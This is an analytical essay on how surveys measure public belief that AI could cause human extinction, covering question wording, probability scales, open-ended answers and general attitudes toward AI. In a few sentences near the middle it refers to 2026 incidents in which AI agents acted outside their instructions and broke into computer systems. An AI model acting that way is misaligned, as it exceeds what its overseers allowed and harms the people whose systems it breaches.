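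The size of the fall also exaggerates how many people must have changed their minds. Suppose five respondents answer 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. When the question uses odds and gives examples, the lower three answer 1 in 100 million, 1 in 50 million and 1 in 30 million, while the other two keep their original answers. The median drops from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The institute's medians would look the same if half the graduates had translated "very unlikely" into the new format and many of the rest still thought the danger substantial.

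When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried this on experts and superforecasters, so nobody knew whether they would respond in the same way. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker for them, since most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be very large. If the superforecasters' median estimate for AI fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would drop from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

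The closeness of the public's percentages to the experts' therefore gives them little support. It is also unclear which specialists to compare them with. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament's results, reports that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. These comparisons can't settle whether the public's figures are overestimates.

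### Noise or a coarse belief

The public's estimates may be noise. The same people gave answers that differed by a factor of 600,000, and similar surveys also disagree. The graduates and the respondents to the Rethink Priorities US poll were both recruited through Prolific, and both gave percentages for extinction by 2100, but the median was 2% among the graduates and 15% in the US poll. Some of that difference may reflect the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, or the fact that the graduates were better educated than the general population.

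Alternatively, people may have a real but rough belief, such as "very unlikely" or "it could well happen", and pick the number that seems to express it on the scale they are given. Rethink Priorities found that 13% of the public put the chance at exactly zero, whereas Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that only 7 of 163 tournament forecasters (4%) did. Some of the people who said zero no doubt think extinction by AI is impossible, but others probably meant "tiny", much as Khan used 15% to mean "not very likely".

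If people's estimates of the chance of extinction are noise, the same person should give a very different answer to the same question a month later, and her estimate should be only weakly related to her other opinions. If the estimates express a coarse belief, they may change a great deal when the scale changes, but people who gave higher estimates on one scale should still give higher ones on another. People should also see more risk over a long period than a short one, and those with high estimates should be more willing to support precautions.

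Several results fit the coarse belief better. For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 US adults in April 2023 about the likelihood of extinction in words instead of numbers. They estimated that 9% of the population thought it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within 50 years, so the longer period had the higher figure, as it should. People who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause in some AI research. The graduates' median for AI was two fifths of their median for all causes when they used percentages and half when they used odds. Their judgement of AI's share of the danger may have stayed roughly the same even though their estimates fell sharply. This is weak evidence, because a risk from one cause can't exceed the risk from all causes, and people may just have halved their previous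 answer.

Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics. This could reflect a general belief that the world is fragile. It could equally reflect a tendency to choose large numbers, in which case the estimates would be stable but have little to do with AI. Asking the same people about an unrelated event with a known probability, such as a fatal bee sting, would help distinguish these explanations.

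The polls suggest that a large part of the public regarded extinction by AI as very unlikely and a sizeable minority regarded it as a real possibility. In the April 2023 poll, about two thirds of Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years "not at all likely". Half the graduates put the chance at 1 in 30 million or less when they could choose odds that low, and most people would call that negligible. These results don't support the stronger claim that most people have a rough belief that the danger is "not negligible". The 15% median came from forcing the people who thought extinction very unlikely and those who thought it a real possibility onto one scale.

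The size of the minority depends on the wording. When YouGov asked in the same month how likely AI was to cause the end of the human race, without a time limit, 17% said very likely and 27% somewhat likely. The total of 44% is twice the 22% that Elsey and Moss found for the next 50 years. People could reasonably give a higher answer when there is no time limit. But "somewhat likely" may also mean less to respondents than "moderately likely", and words generally convey probabilities poorly. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that they distinguished low from high probabilities better when given numbers than when given words.

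Elsey and Moss also checked whether respondents were hiding their real views, perhaps for fear of seeming irrational. They asked people to guess what share of the population thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. A few respondents may have hidden their views, but people may just as well have overestimated how worried others were.

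### Better questions and newer estimates

Researchers have begun to explain the probability scale before asking respondents to use it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI systems will have experiences of their own, told respondents that an event with a 50% likelihood is as likely to happen as not. This should discourage people from answering 50 when they mean "no idea", but it doesn't help with very small chances.

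*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking about very small probabilities in stages. A respondent would first say whether the chance was between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and only then give a number. The pollster could also check her answers with her. If she puts extinction from any cause at 5% and extinction from AI at 4%, the pollster could ask whether she really thinks AI accounts for four fifths of the danger. The post argues that people are much more likely to overstate a very small probability than to understate it, because they rarely think about anything on that scale. If so, medians from percentage questions are higher than the probabilities people actually believe.

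Researchers can check people's estimates of the risk of death from lightning or falling fridges against records, but they can't do this for extinction. Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov has been leading an experiment that uses such accidents to compare ways of asking about small risks. Its early results in 2024, from a few hundred people, suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. A method that works for rare accidents might still fail for extinction from AI, which has no past cases.

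Newer figures from the general public are scarce. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares asked the 89 people in their Harvard audience for a probability and their confidence in it, and the median estimate after the event was 70%. The question was about "extinction or severe disempowerment" if AI development continues unimpeded, which covers more outcomes than extinction and excludes anything governments might do to prevent it. The 70% figure is not evidence that estimates have risen from the 15% found in 2023, because the audience was unusual and the difference in wording alone would rule out the comparison.

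## What people name when no answers are offered

People answer open-ended questions in their own words, so these questions measure what comes to mind first. People who tend to agree with survey statements have nothing to agree with, and those who have never thought about AI are unlikely to mention it. Pollsters have either asked about extinction to see whether people bring up AI, or asked about AI to see whether people bring up catastrophe.

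Coders then sort thousands of short answers into categories, or codes, to calculate percentages. They must decide whether "robots" or "technology" counts as AI, and whether "war" means nuclear war. A respondent who writes "nuclear war" because she expects a computer to start one is counted in the nuclear category.

People may believe that AI could cause human extinction and still not name it when a pollster asks for likely causes. Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% from nuclear war, 6% from climate change, 4% from a pandemic and 3% from AI. If he is asked for three causes, he will leave AI out, although his 3% matches the AI experts' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. People may also name AI without being worried about it. A woman who thinks extinction is practically impossible may still answer "robots" because of a film, if she needs a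 third cause. Her answer shows only that she connects AI with extinction.

### Likely causes of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks ("xrisk" in its titles), has asked Americans about causes of extinction since December 2022. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, about 300 US adults from the Prolific panel list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. "Robots" and "computers" count as naming AI, but "technology" does not. In the first survey, 7% named AI. When the group asked Dutch respondents, about 11% did.

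These samples are small, and the organisation does not report weighting them. A commenter on *Paper summary*, a forum post about Alexia Georgiadis's paper on the American and Dutch surveys, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

A larger survey in Britain dealt with some of these problems. From 31 July to 2 August 2024, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked adults on Prolific to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. People did not know the subject until they opened the survey, which made it harder for those with a special interest in extinction to opt in. Of the 1,496 who began, 1,452 remained after the researchers removed residents of Northern Ireland and people who failed an attention check or gave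 no usable answer. The researchers weighted the results by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much of the coding. It put each answer into one of 18 risk categories, or into "other" or "nonsense", and rated how well the answer fitted. In a second pass, it received each answer with the definition of its category and confirmed or disputed the choice. A person then checked the sorted answers and made the final decision. Robots and artificial intelligence shared one category, and vaguer references to technology went into another.

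An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI when no answers are offered. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events were at 25%, and natural disasters at 10%. The order at the top depends on how the answers are coded, because many people wrote only "war". When Elsey and Moss combined war of every kind with weapons of mass destruction, the total was 75%, ahead of the 65% for climate change and other environmental damage.

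The limit of three answers also affects which groups appear to worry about AI. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, and the researchers had no firm explanation. They suggested that Reform voters seldom mention climate change and so have an answer left for something less obvious. A similar pattern appeared in the United States in April 2023, when Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats would pick AI from a list as the most likely cause of extinction. Democrats were far more likely to pick climate change. Neither result is good evidence that people on the right fear AI more.

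The Existential Risk Observatory calls people who name AI "aware" of the risk. Readers of an earlier post in its series, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, objected that someone may have heard the claim about AI and still think other causes likelier. The author accepted the point but doubted that it mattered much, since few people have three other serious worries about extinction. The British results make that reply look weak, because about nine in ten respondents gave three codable causes and most of them did not name AI. They may not have been seriously worried about any of these causes, but they could still list three. The share who name AI is therefore probably well below the share who have heard that it might be dangerous.

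### What a list adds

A pollster who offers a list of causes reminds people of ones they might have forgotten and implies that each is a respectable answer. The table starts with polls that offered no list and ends with polls that asked about each cause separately. Dashes mark figures missing from the pollsters' accounts.

| What respondents did | Where and when | AI | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemics |
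|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote down three causes | US, December 2022 | 7% | – | – | – |
| Wrote down three causes | Netherlands | 11% | – | – | – |
| Wrote down three causes | US, April 2023 | 12% | – | – | – |
| Wrote down three causes | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% | 42% | 58% | 37% |
| Picked the single likeliest cause from a list | US, April 2023 | 4% | 42% | – | 8% |
| Picked up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% | 55% | 38% | 29% |
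| Rated their concern about each cause | US, April 2023 | 46% | 66% | 52% | 53% |

YouGov's 46%, the 12% who named AI unprompted and the 4% who picked it as the most likely cause are all American figures from April 2023, so a change in the news can hardly explain the differences between them. The samples differed, but not by enough to explain such a large gap.

The two British polls show the effect of offering a list most clearly. In the 2023 poll, by YouGov, 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. These percentages understate the difference, because Elsey and Moss note that YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, whereas nearly everyone in their own survey gave three. AI therefore made up about 8% of the answers picked from the list, but only about 3% of those people wrote themselves. A smaller share of people picked climate change,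 pandemics and cosmic events from the list than named them unprompted, as one would expect when people give fewer answers. The share was larger for nuclear war, probably because people who would have written "war" found no closer match.

Elsey and Moss offer two explanations for why AI gains when people choose from a list. Some people may never think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it. Others may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list makes it an acceptable answer. Those who keep quiet have a worry that an open question misses, while those who hadn't thought of AI have at most the beginnings of one. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking people, after showing the list, whether they had thought of AI before they saw it, though some would misremember.

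Asking people to choose only one cause hides everyone who ranks AI second. The 4% who chose AI come from the same Rethink Priorities poll in which 22% thought extinction by AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely. So at least 18% thought it was a real possibility but chose another cause, most often nuclear war. Even so, AI ranked behind asteroids, which were a familiar extinction risk long before chatbots and posed no new threat that spring.

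When people rate each cause separately, the causes no longer compete, so a respondent can express concern about nuclear weapons, climate change and AI all at once. In the April 2023 polls, rating causes separately raised the figure for AI from 4% to 46%, but the figure for nuclear war only from 42% to 66%. Most people who worry about AI as a cause of extinction evidently worry more about something else, which a poll only about AI cannot show.

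### The rise since 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked its question several times. The share of Americans naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in the latest survey, which followed a summer of heavily reported incidents with AI agents.

With 300 respondents, chance can move a result like 34% by about five points in either direction. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably is not, and chance cannot explain the overall rise from 7% to 34%. The lack of weighting matters less for the trend than for the level, because a sample with the same bias each time can still show a change. This reasoning fails if Prolific's users have changed, for instance if more of them now work with AI or have taken other surveys about it.

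The Existential Risk Observatory says that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself, since some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. It tentatively attributes the increase to faster progress in AI and to the summer's events. Both explanations are plausible, but the last two surveys were about nine months apart, and the data don't show when in that period the change happened. News also affects answers to open questions more than answers to most other questions. After a summer of headlines about AI agents breaking into computer systems, some people who would have written "asteroid" a year earlier will have written "AI" without having become any more afraid.

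The older unprompted figures are nevertheless out of date for the United States, and the British 9%, which predates the incidents by two years, probably is too. In 2023 it was fair to say that hardly anyone thought of AI when asked about extinction, but about a third of an American online sample now does. That is still less than half of the Quinnipiac University Poll's 73%, even though people practically have to name something when answering the open question.

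### What people fear from AI

When pollsters ask an open question about the harms of AI, catastrophe has to come to mind before other AI harms, such as lost jobs, cheating at school and fake videos, rather than before other kinds of threat, such as nuclear war.

The best evidence comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Unlike Prolific, Pew recruits its panel at random. It first asked how high the risks of AI were for society, and 57% said high or very high. Pew then asked 1,515 of these people, all from a random half of the sample, for the main reason behind their answer.

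The most common reason, at 27%, was that AI weakens human abilities and connections, mostly by making people lazy or dependent. Damage to accurate information, such as fake images that people can't tell from real ones, came second at 18%. Human control of AI came third at 17%, with 9% mentioning AI taking over and 8% a lack of control. Scams, hacking and other bad uses were mentioned by 11%, and job loss by 9%. Another 16% gave no answer. An answer could fall under more than one heading, so the figures do not add up to 100%.

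Pew had no separate code for extinction. It presumably counted people who wrote that AI would kill everyone under "AI taking over", along with people who meant that machines would run offices and schools. The broader category is even less specific. To illustrate worries about control, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) quotes a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI and feared upheaval for everyone. He may have meant mass unemployment. The 17% is therefore a generous estimate of how many people were thinking of catastrophe.

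Seventeen per cent of the 57% who rated the risks high is about 10% of all adults, and the 9% of that group who mentioned a takeover are about 5%. People who rated the risks medium or low were not asked the question, and a few of them might also have mentioned control. Job loss also comes to only about 5% of adults by this calculation. Many more Americans than that clearly worry about jobs, so the low figure for takeover doesn't show that few people fear one.

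Closed questions again produce far larger numbers. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll from the autumn of 2026, in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. One respondent, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody, and said that people relate to it. A poll asking for his single main reason would have counted him under jobs. He is only one man, but his answers show how someone can fear catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

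People name job loss much more often in some other open-ended surveys. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that it was the dominant theme, by a wide margin, when people described how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. That question lends itself to answers about work, because few people expect human extinction within five years and a gradual loss of skills is hard to date. Pew's question was about risks to society and set no time limit, which leaves more room for other harms.

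For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 US adults record spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April 2026. When asked a general question about how they felt, the largest group, 33%, gave answers that the firm classed as concerned but mixed. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. A few people remarked, unprompted, that even the builders of AI do not seem to feel in control of it. Slingshot gives no share for extinction or takeover, which suggests that neither was a main theme, though the firm might have counted such answers under regulation if it was not looking for them.

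Offering a list of possible answers changes the results for ordinary harms too. For a survey by Anthropic, YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. More than half feared losing their jobs and their independent thinking to AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. In Pew's survey, only 9% of those who rated AI's risks high mentioned jobs in their own words. So the gap between prompted and unprompted worry is not unique to extinction, and the gap alone cannot show that fear of extinction is shallow.

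All of these surveys except AP-NORC's, which used closed questions, were done before the incidents of summer 2026. Worries about control were probably among those that grew most, since the incidents involved AI agents acting outside their instructions, but nobody can tell from the earlier surveys how much they grew.

### Why people reject the CAIS statement

Open-ended answers can also help explain responses to a closed question. After its 2023 poll on the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement and why. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, one researcher coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed, and a second reviewed the codes. The results are unweighted, and a comment could fall under several themes.

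The most common objection, in 36% of the comments, was that other problems mattered more. Many people took the statement to mean that AI was as bad as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Only 23% said outright that AI would not cause extinction, and some of those still wanted controls on it for other reasons. Another 22% said that AI was not a threat yet, including one who could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down a text message reliably.

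Smaller groups said that humans would always control AI (9%), that it had benefits (9%), or that it was incapable of such harm, usually because it has no feelings or consciousness (5%). About 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. People who denied the danger itself, whether flatly or because they thought AI was controllable, incapable or fictional, made up at most about two fifths of those who disagreed, assuming no comment fell under two of these themes. The rest mostly objected to the priority or the timing. The 26% disagreement in the original poll is therefore higher than the share of Americans who think extinction by AI is impossible.

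But here too, people may have reasons they don't mention. Someone who wrote that climate change was more urgent may also have thought extinction by AI absurd and not said so, and the researchers coded only what people stated. They also point out that people may not know why they hold a view and may invent a reason when a survey asks for one.

The comments also help explain why young adults were more worried than older ones in YouGov's poll, yet the most likely to disagree with the CAIS statement. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. The older half were somewhat more likely to reject the idea of extinction outright (28% to 19%). A young person who fears AI but fears climate change more would fit both polls. The researchers found these differences while exploring the data rather than testing a prediction,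 so they need confirming in a larger sample.

Rethink Priorities did not formally code the comments of people who agreed with the statement, because those comments were less informative. Many only repeated that AI was risky and that somebody should take it seriously. Such comments could come from people with no real opinion on the question, or from people with a sincere fear that they cannot put into words.

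## Whether fear of extinction is a general dislike of AI

People may have a single good or bad feeling about AI and use it to answer every question about harm. This could also explain the vague comments from people who agreed with the CAIS statement, and it would mean that polls about extinction mostly measure how popular AI is.

### Judging risks by feeling

The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it ("affect") instead of weighing them separately. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judge an activity to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and that this depends on their overall evaluation of the activity. Psychologists proposed the heuristic to explain this pattern. One might expect the opposite pattern, because risky technologies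 that remain in use tend to be useful, since people would otherwise ban them.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether feeling was responsible by asking 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to pesticides. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, which left little time to reason. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means one rating always falls as the other rises. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 30 people, but the relationship was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

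In a second experiment, American students rated three technologies before and after reading a short text about either the risks or the benefits. A text describing nuclear power as safe lowered its average risk rating from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.3 to 6.0, though it did not mention benefits. Only half of the texts changed the rating they were meant to change. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

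In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons. They again found the inverse relationship, except that reading about low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier. They point out that neither experiment showed that feelings explain the relationship. Some people may take "how beneficial is it?" to mean benefit on balance, and subtract the risks before answering.

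These experiments compared risks with benefits, whereas the hypothesis about extinction concerns two kinds of harm. If one feeling can affect ratings as different as risk and benefit, it could easily affect ratings of two harms, but that needs separate evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose a pollster asks people to rate the danger that AI will destroy jobs, fill the news with fakes and cause human extinction. The correlation is 0.72 between answers about jobs and fakes, 0.63 between jobs and extinction, and 0.56 between fakes and extinction. People who worry about one of these dangers tend to worry about the others.

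Factor analysis is a way of checking whether a few unmeasured variables, called factors, could produce such correlations. In the simplest model, each answer combines one general feeling about AI, *F*, with something unrelated to the other answers:

answer = λF + remainder

The loading, λ, is the correlation between the answer and the general feeling. If nothing else connects two answers, their correlation is the product of their loadings. The loading for extinction therefore follows from the three correlations:

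λ² = (0.63 × 0.56) / 0.72 = 0.49, so λ = 0.7

The same calculation gives loadings of 0.9 for jobs and 0.8 for fakes. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance (how much people's answers differ) that the factor accounts for, so general feeling accounts for 49% of the variance in answers about extinction.

The other 51% could come from a distinct fear of extinction or from careless clicking, and three questions are too few to tell which. They are also too few to test the model, because almost any three positive correlations will yield three loadings. The pollster needs a second question about extinction, in different words. Suppose its correlations with the jobs and fakes questions match those of the first extinction question, so its loading is also 0.7. If only general feeling connects the two extinction questions, their correlation should be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it is 0.85 instead,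 the extra 0.36 indicates a separate extinction factor. General feeling would then account for 49% of the variance in each question, views specific to extinction for 36%, and noise for 15%. Some of the 36% might still come from similar wording.

A simpler test is to compare people with the same general attitude to AI and see whether those who worry more about extinction also differ in other ways, such as support for regulation. But a single question measures a general attitude poorly. If there is only one factor and the pollster measures it by the answer about jobs, the correlation between worry about fakes and worry about extinction falls from 0.56 to about 0.20 among people who gave the same answer about jobs. With a perfect measure it would fall to zero, because this version of the example includes no separate fear of extinction, but an incautious analyst would take the 0.20 as evidence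 of one.

A shared factor could also be the expectation that AI will become extremely powerful, rather than dislike. People who expect this will expect AI to do more harm of every kind, and probably more good as well. If the shared factor is dislike, people who fear extinction should see few benefits in AI.

### How closely answers about AI go together

Recent surveys suggest that attitudes to AI have a lot in common. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans whether AI would have a good or bad effect on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life, and also measured eight concerns about particular uses of AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) includes three questions about harm, including one about harm to future generations. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* uses a short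 scale with three questions about fear of AI.

All three report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions. Alpha rises with the number of questions, *k*, and with the average correlation between them. If the answers to each question vary about equally, that average correlation is α / (k − (k − 1)α).

| Survey | Questions | Alpha | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
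| *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* | 3 on harm from AI | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* | 5 on AI's effects | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* | 8 on concerns about uses of AI | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence* | 3 on fear of AI | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The 0.70 correlation is striking because jobs and healthcare are very different subjects. The 0.82 correlation is less striking because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which inflates correlations between statements that all describe harm. *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* quotes one statement from the fear scale in the last row, "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". The scale's low average correlation could mean that fear of extinction is distinct from a general dislike of AI, but it could equally mean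 that the scale's three questions measure fear badly.

Other researchers measure positive and negative opinions of AI separately. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale has 12 positive statements and 8 negative ones, and *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports that the scale's developers advise against combining them into one score. This is evidence against a single overall feeling about AI, good or bad, but it may be weak. Someone who agrees with every statement will endorse both kinds, which makes positive and negative opinions look less opposed than they are.

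*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers nine countries, also measures benefits and risks separately, but its four questions about risk group existential threats with social, economic and political ones. As in the worked example, researchers cannot tell whether fear of extinction is a separate factor from a scale with only one question about it, although grouping the risks is convenient for those studying other things.

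All these correlations also describe whole samples. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) objects that most research of this kind cannot detect groups of people who combine their concerns in different ways. If most people had one general feeling about AI and a tenth feared extinction but liked everything else about it, the overall correlations would still be high.

### Seventy-one statements in Germany

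*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 adults in Germany about 71 statements describing what AI might do within ten years. Each person saw a random 15 and rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how good or bad it was overall. The table shows the average ratings for six of the statements, on scales from −100 to +100.

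| In ten years, AI... | Likely | Risky | Useful | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −29 | +65 | −26 | −43 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −14 | −34 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 | +16 |

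On average, respondents rated the destruction of humanity by AI about as bad as AI judges, and less risky. They thought AI judges even less likely than extinction, so they may not have rated extinction less risky just because they thought it unlikely. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick impressions rather than careful assessments, and half of the respondents finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes. Still, respondents did not rate every unpleasant statement the same. They expected crime and job losses but doubted that AI would destroy humanity.

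Perceived risk and benefit together explain 96% of the variance in overall value across the study's 71 statements, after averaging the ratings of each statement. Benefit alone explains 82% and risk alone 64%, and these shares overlap because people tended to see the riskier developments as less useful. The result means that people consider developments bad when they find them risky and useless, as one would expect. It does not show that each person has one feeling about AI. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found lower figures of 84% for 52 Germans and 63% for 60 Chinese, perhaps partly because only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement.

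Differences between people are more relevant. Germans who saw more risk in AI on average saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), broadly as the affect heuristic predicts. Some of this correlation is an artefact, because people who happened to get a nastier set of 15 statements would report more risk and less benefit whatever they thought of AI. People who expected more of the statements to come true also saw slightly more risk (0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14). A single good or bad feeling about AI would push perceived risk and benefit in opposite directions, so people's beliefs about how much AI will be able to do also seem to matter a little.

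### Extinction with general attitude held constant

The April 2023 poll by Elsey and Moss comes closest to testing fear of extinction separately from other views of AI. They asked respondents whether AI would do more good or more harm, whether it would cause extinction, whether it would become more intelligent than people, and how much they worried about it in daily life. They then examined each answer while holding constant the other answers and characteristics such as age, sex and party. Expecting extinction was still linked to supporting a pause, and people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely also worried more.

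Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely associated with worry than expecting extinction was. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find lost jobs easier to imagine than extinction, or that the question about good and harm may capture everything people like or dislike about AI. The association between belief in extinction and support for a federal agency to regulate AI was not robust. Overall, these results suggest that beliefs about extinction have some influence of their own. The evidence is modest, because one question about good and harm cannot fully capture people's attitude to AI, and the remaining associations could be of the same kind as the 0.20 in the worked example.

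Age differences are better evidence that fear of extinction is more than a general dislike of AI. In the same poll, the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause, but older people thought extinction by AI less likely than younger people did. In the German study, older people saw more risk and less benefit in AI generally. Older Americans were also much more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, which probably explains why they expected extinction less. People's answers about extinction therefore seem to depend partly on what they think AI will be able to do.

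### Liking AI and still fearing it

Many people who agree that AI is an extinction risk are not hostile to it. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of US adults expected more good than harm from AI, 31% expected more harm than good, and 19% expected equal amounts of both. Less than two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed with the CAIS statement. Even if everyone in the 31% agreed with the statement, the other 28 points, nearly half of those who agreed, must have come from people who did not expect more harm than good.

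This calculation combines two samples, though both came from the same panel and were weighted in the same way by the same researchers. It also assumes the 59% is accurate. If respondents' tendency to agree with statements inflated that figure by seven points, the 28 points would fall to 21. The 48% is less certain, because a Monmouth University poll from early 2023, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answer options, found that only 9% expected more good than harm. But 41% in the Monmouth poll expected more harm than good, which is well below 59%.

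In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, the same people answered both questions, and the pattern was similar even though opinion of AI had become more negative. 73% were concerned about human survival, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought it would do more good. Therefore, at least 20% of Americans were concerned about survival but did not expect AI to make their lives worse on balance, and at least 7% were concerned but expected it to make their lives better.

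These figures show that some people who are not hostile to AI still report fear of extinction, but a single general feeling about AI could still explain all the answers. If everyone were ranked from 0 (loves AI) to 10 (hates it), a person at 4 might say that AI does more good than harm and still agree that extinction deserves attention, because agreeing with the CAIS statement requires only mild unease. Someone at 1 would reject the statement, and someone at 8 would agree with it and also say that AI does more harm than good. The two questions would then divide people at different points on the same scale.

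The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much answers can differ between subjects. It surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, and 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. So at least 40% expected AI to help medical research but did not expect it to be good for the country overall. This is compatible with the high correlations in other surveys. People who like AI more may be more optimistic about every subject, while nearly everyone is more optimistic about medicine than about subjects like relations with China, where only 5% expected a positive effect.

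In the Annenberg survey, people's general attitude to AI was closely related to their views on regulation. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Among the 84 people who expected a very positive effect, 43% did. So dislike of AI explains much of the difference in support for more regulation, but many enthusiasts want it too. The survey did not ask about extinction, so it cannot show whether fear of catastrophe was one of the enthusiasts' reasons.

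### Distrust of the companies

People could also give the same worried answers because they distrust the companies that make AI. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Someone might use a chatbot every day, like it, and still think its makers would take reckless risks for money.

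The 74% and the 73% who were concerned about human survival may not be the same people. At least 47% of adults must hold both views, and about 54% would if the two were unrelated. The published results do not include the actual overlap, so they cannot show whether distrust and fear of catastrophe go together.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Some people may hear a question about AI and human survival as a question about technology billionaires, and say they are concerned because they dislike those billionaires. They would be misreporting their view of the danger. Others would be reporting theirs accurately, and their distrust may be a good reason for fear, because a dangerous technology is more likely to cause a catastrophe if careless people control it.

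Survey questions can mix fear of AI with distrust of the companies that build it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies partly by asking whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. A person who trusts the companies' intentions might still say no because she thinks the technology will become uncontrollable. The survey would then count her fear of AI as distrust of the industry.

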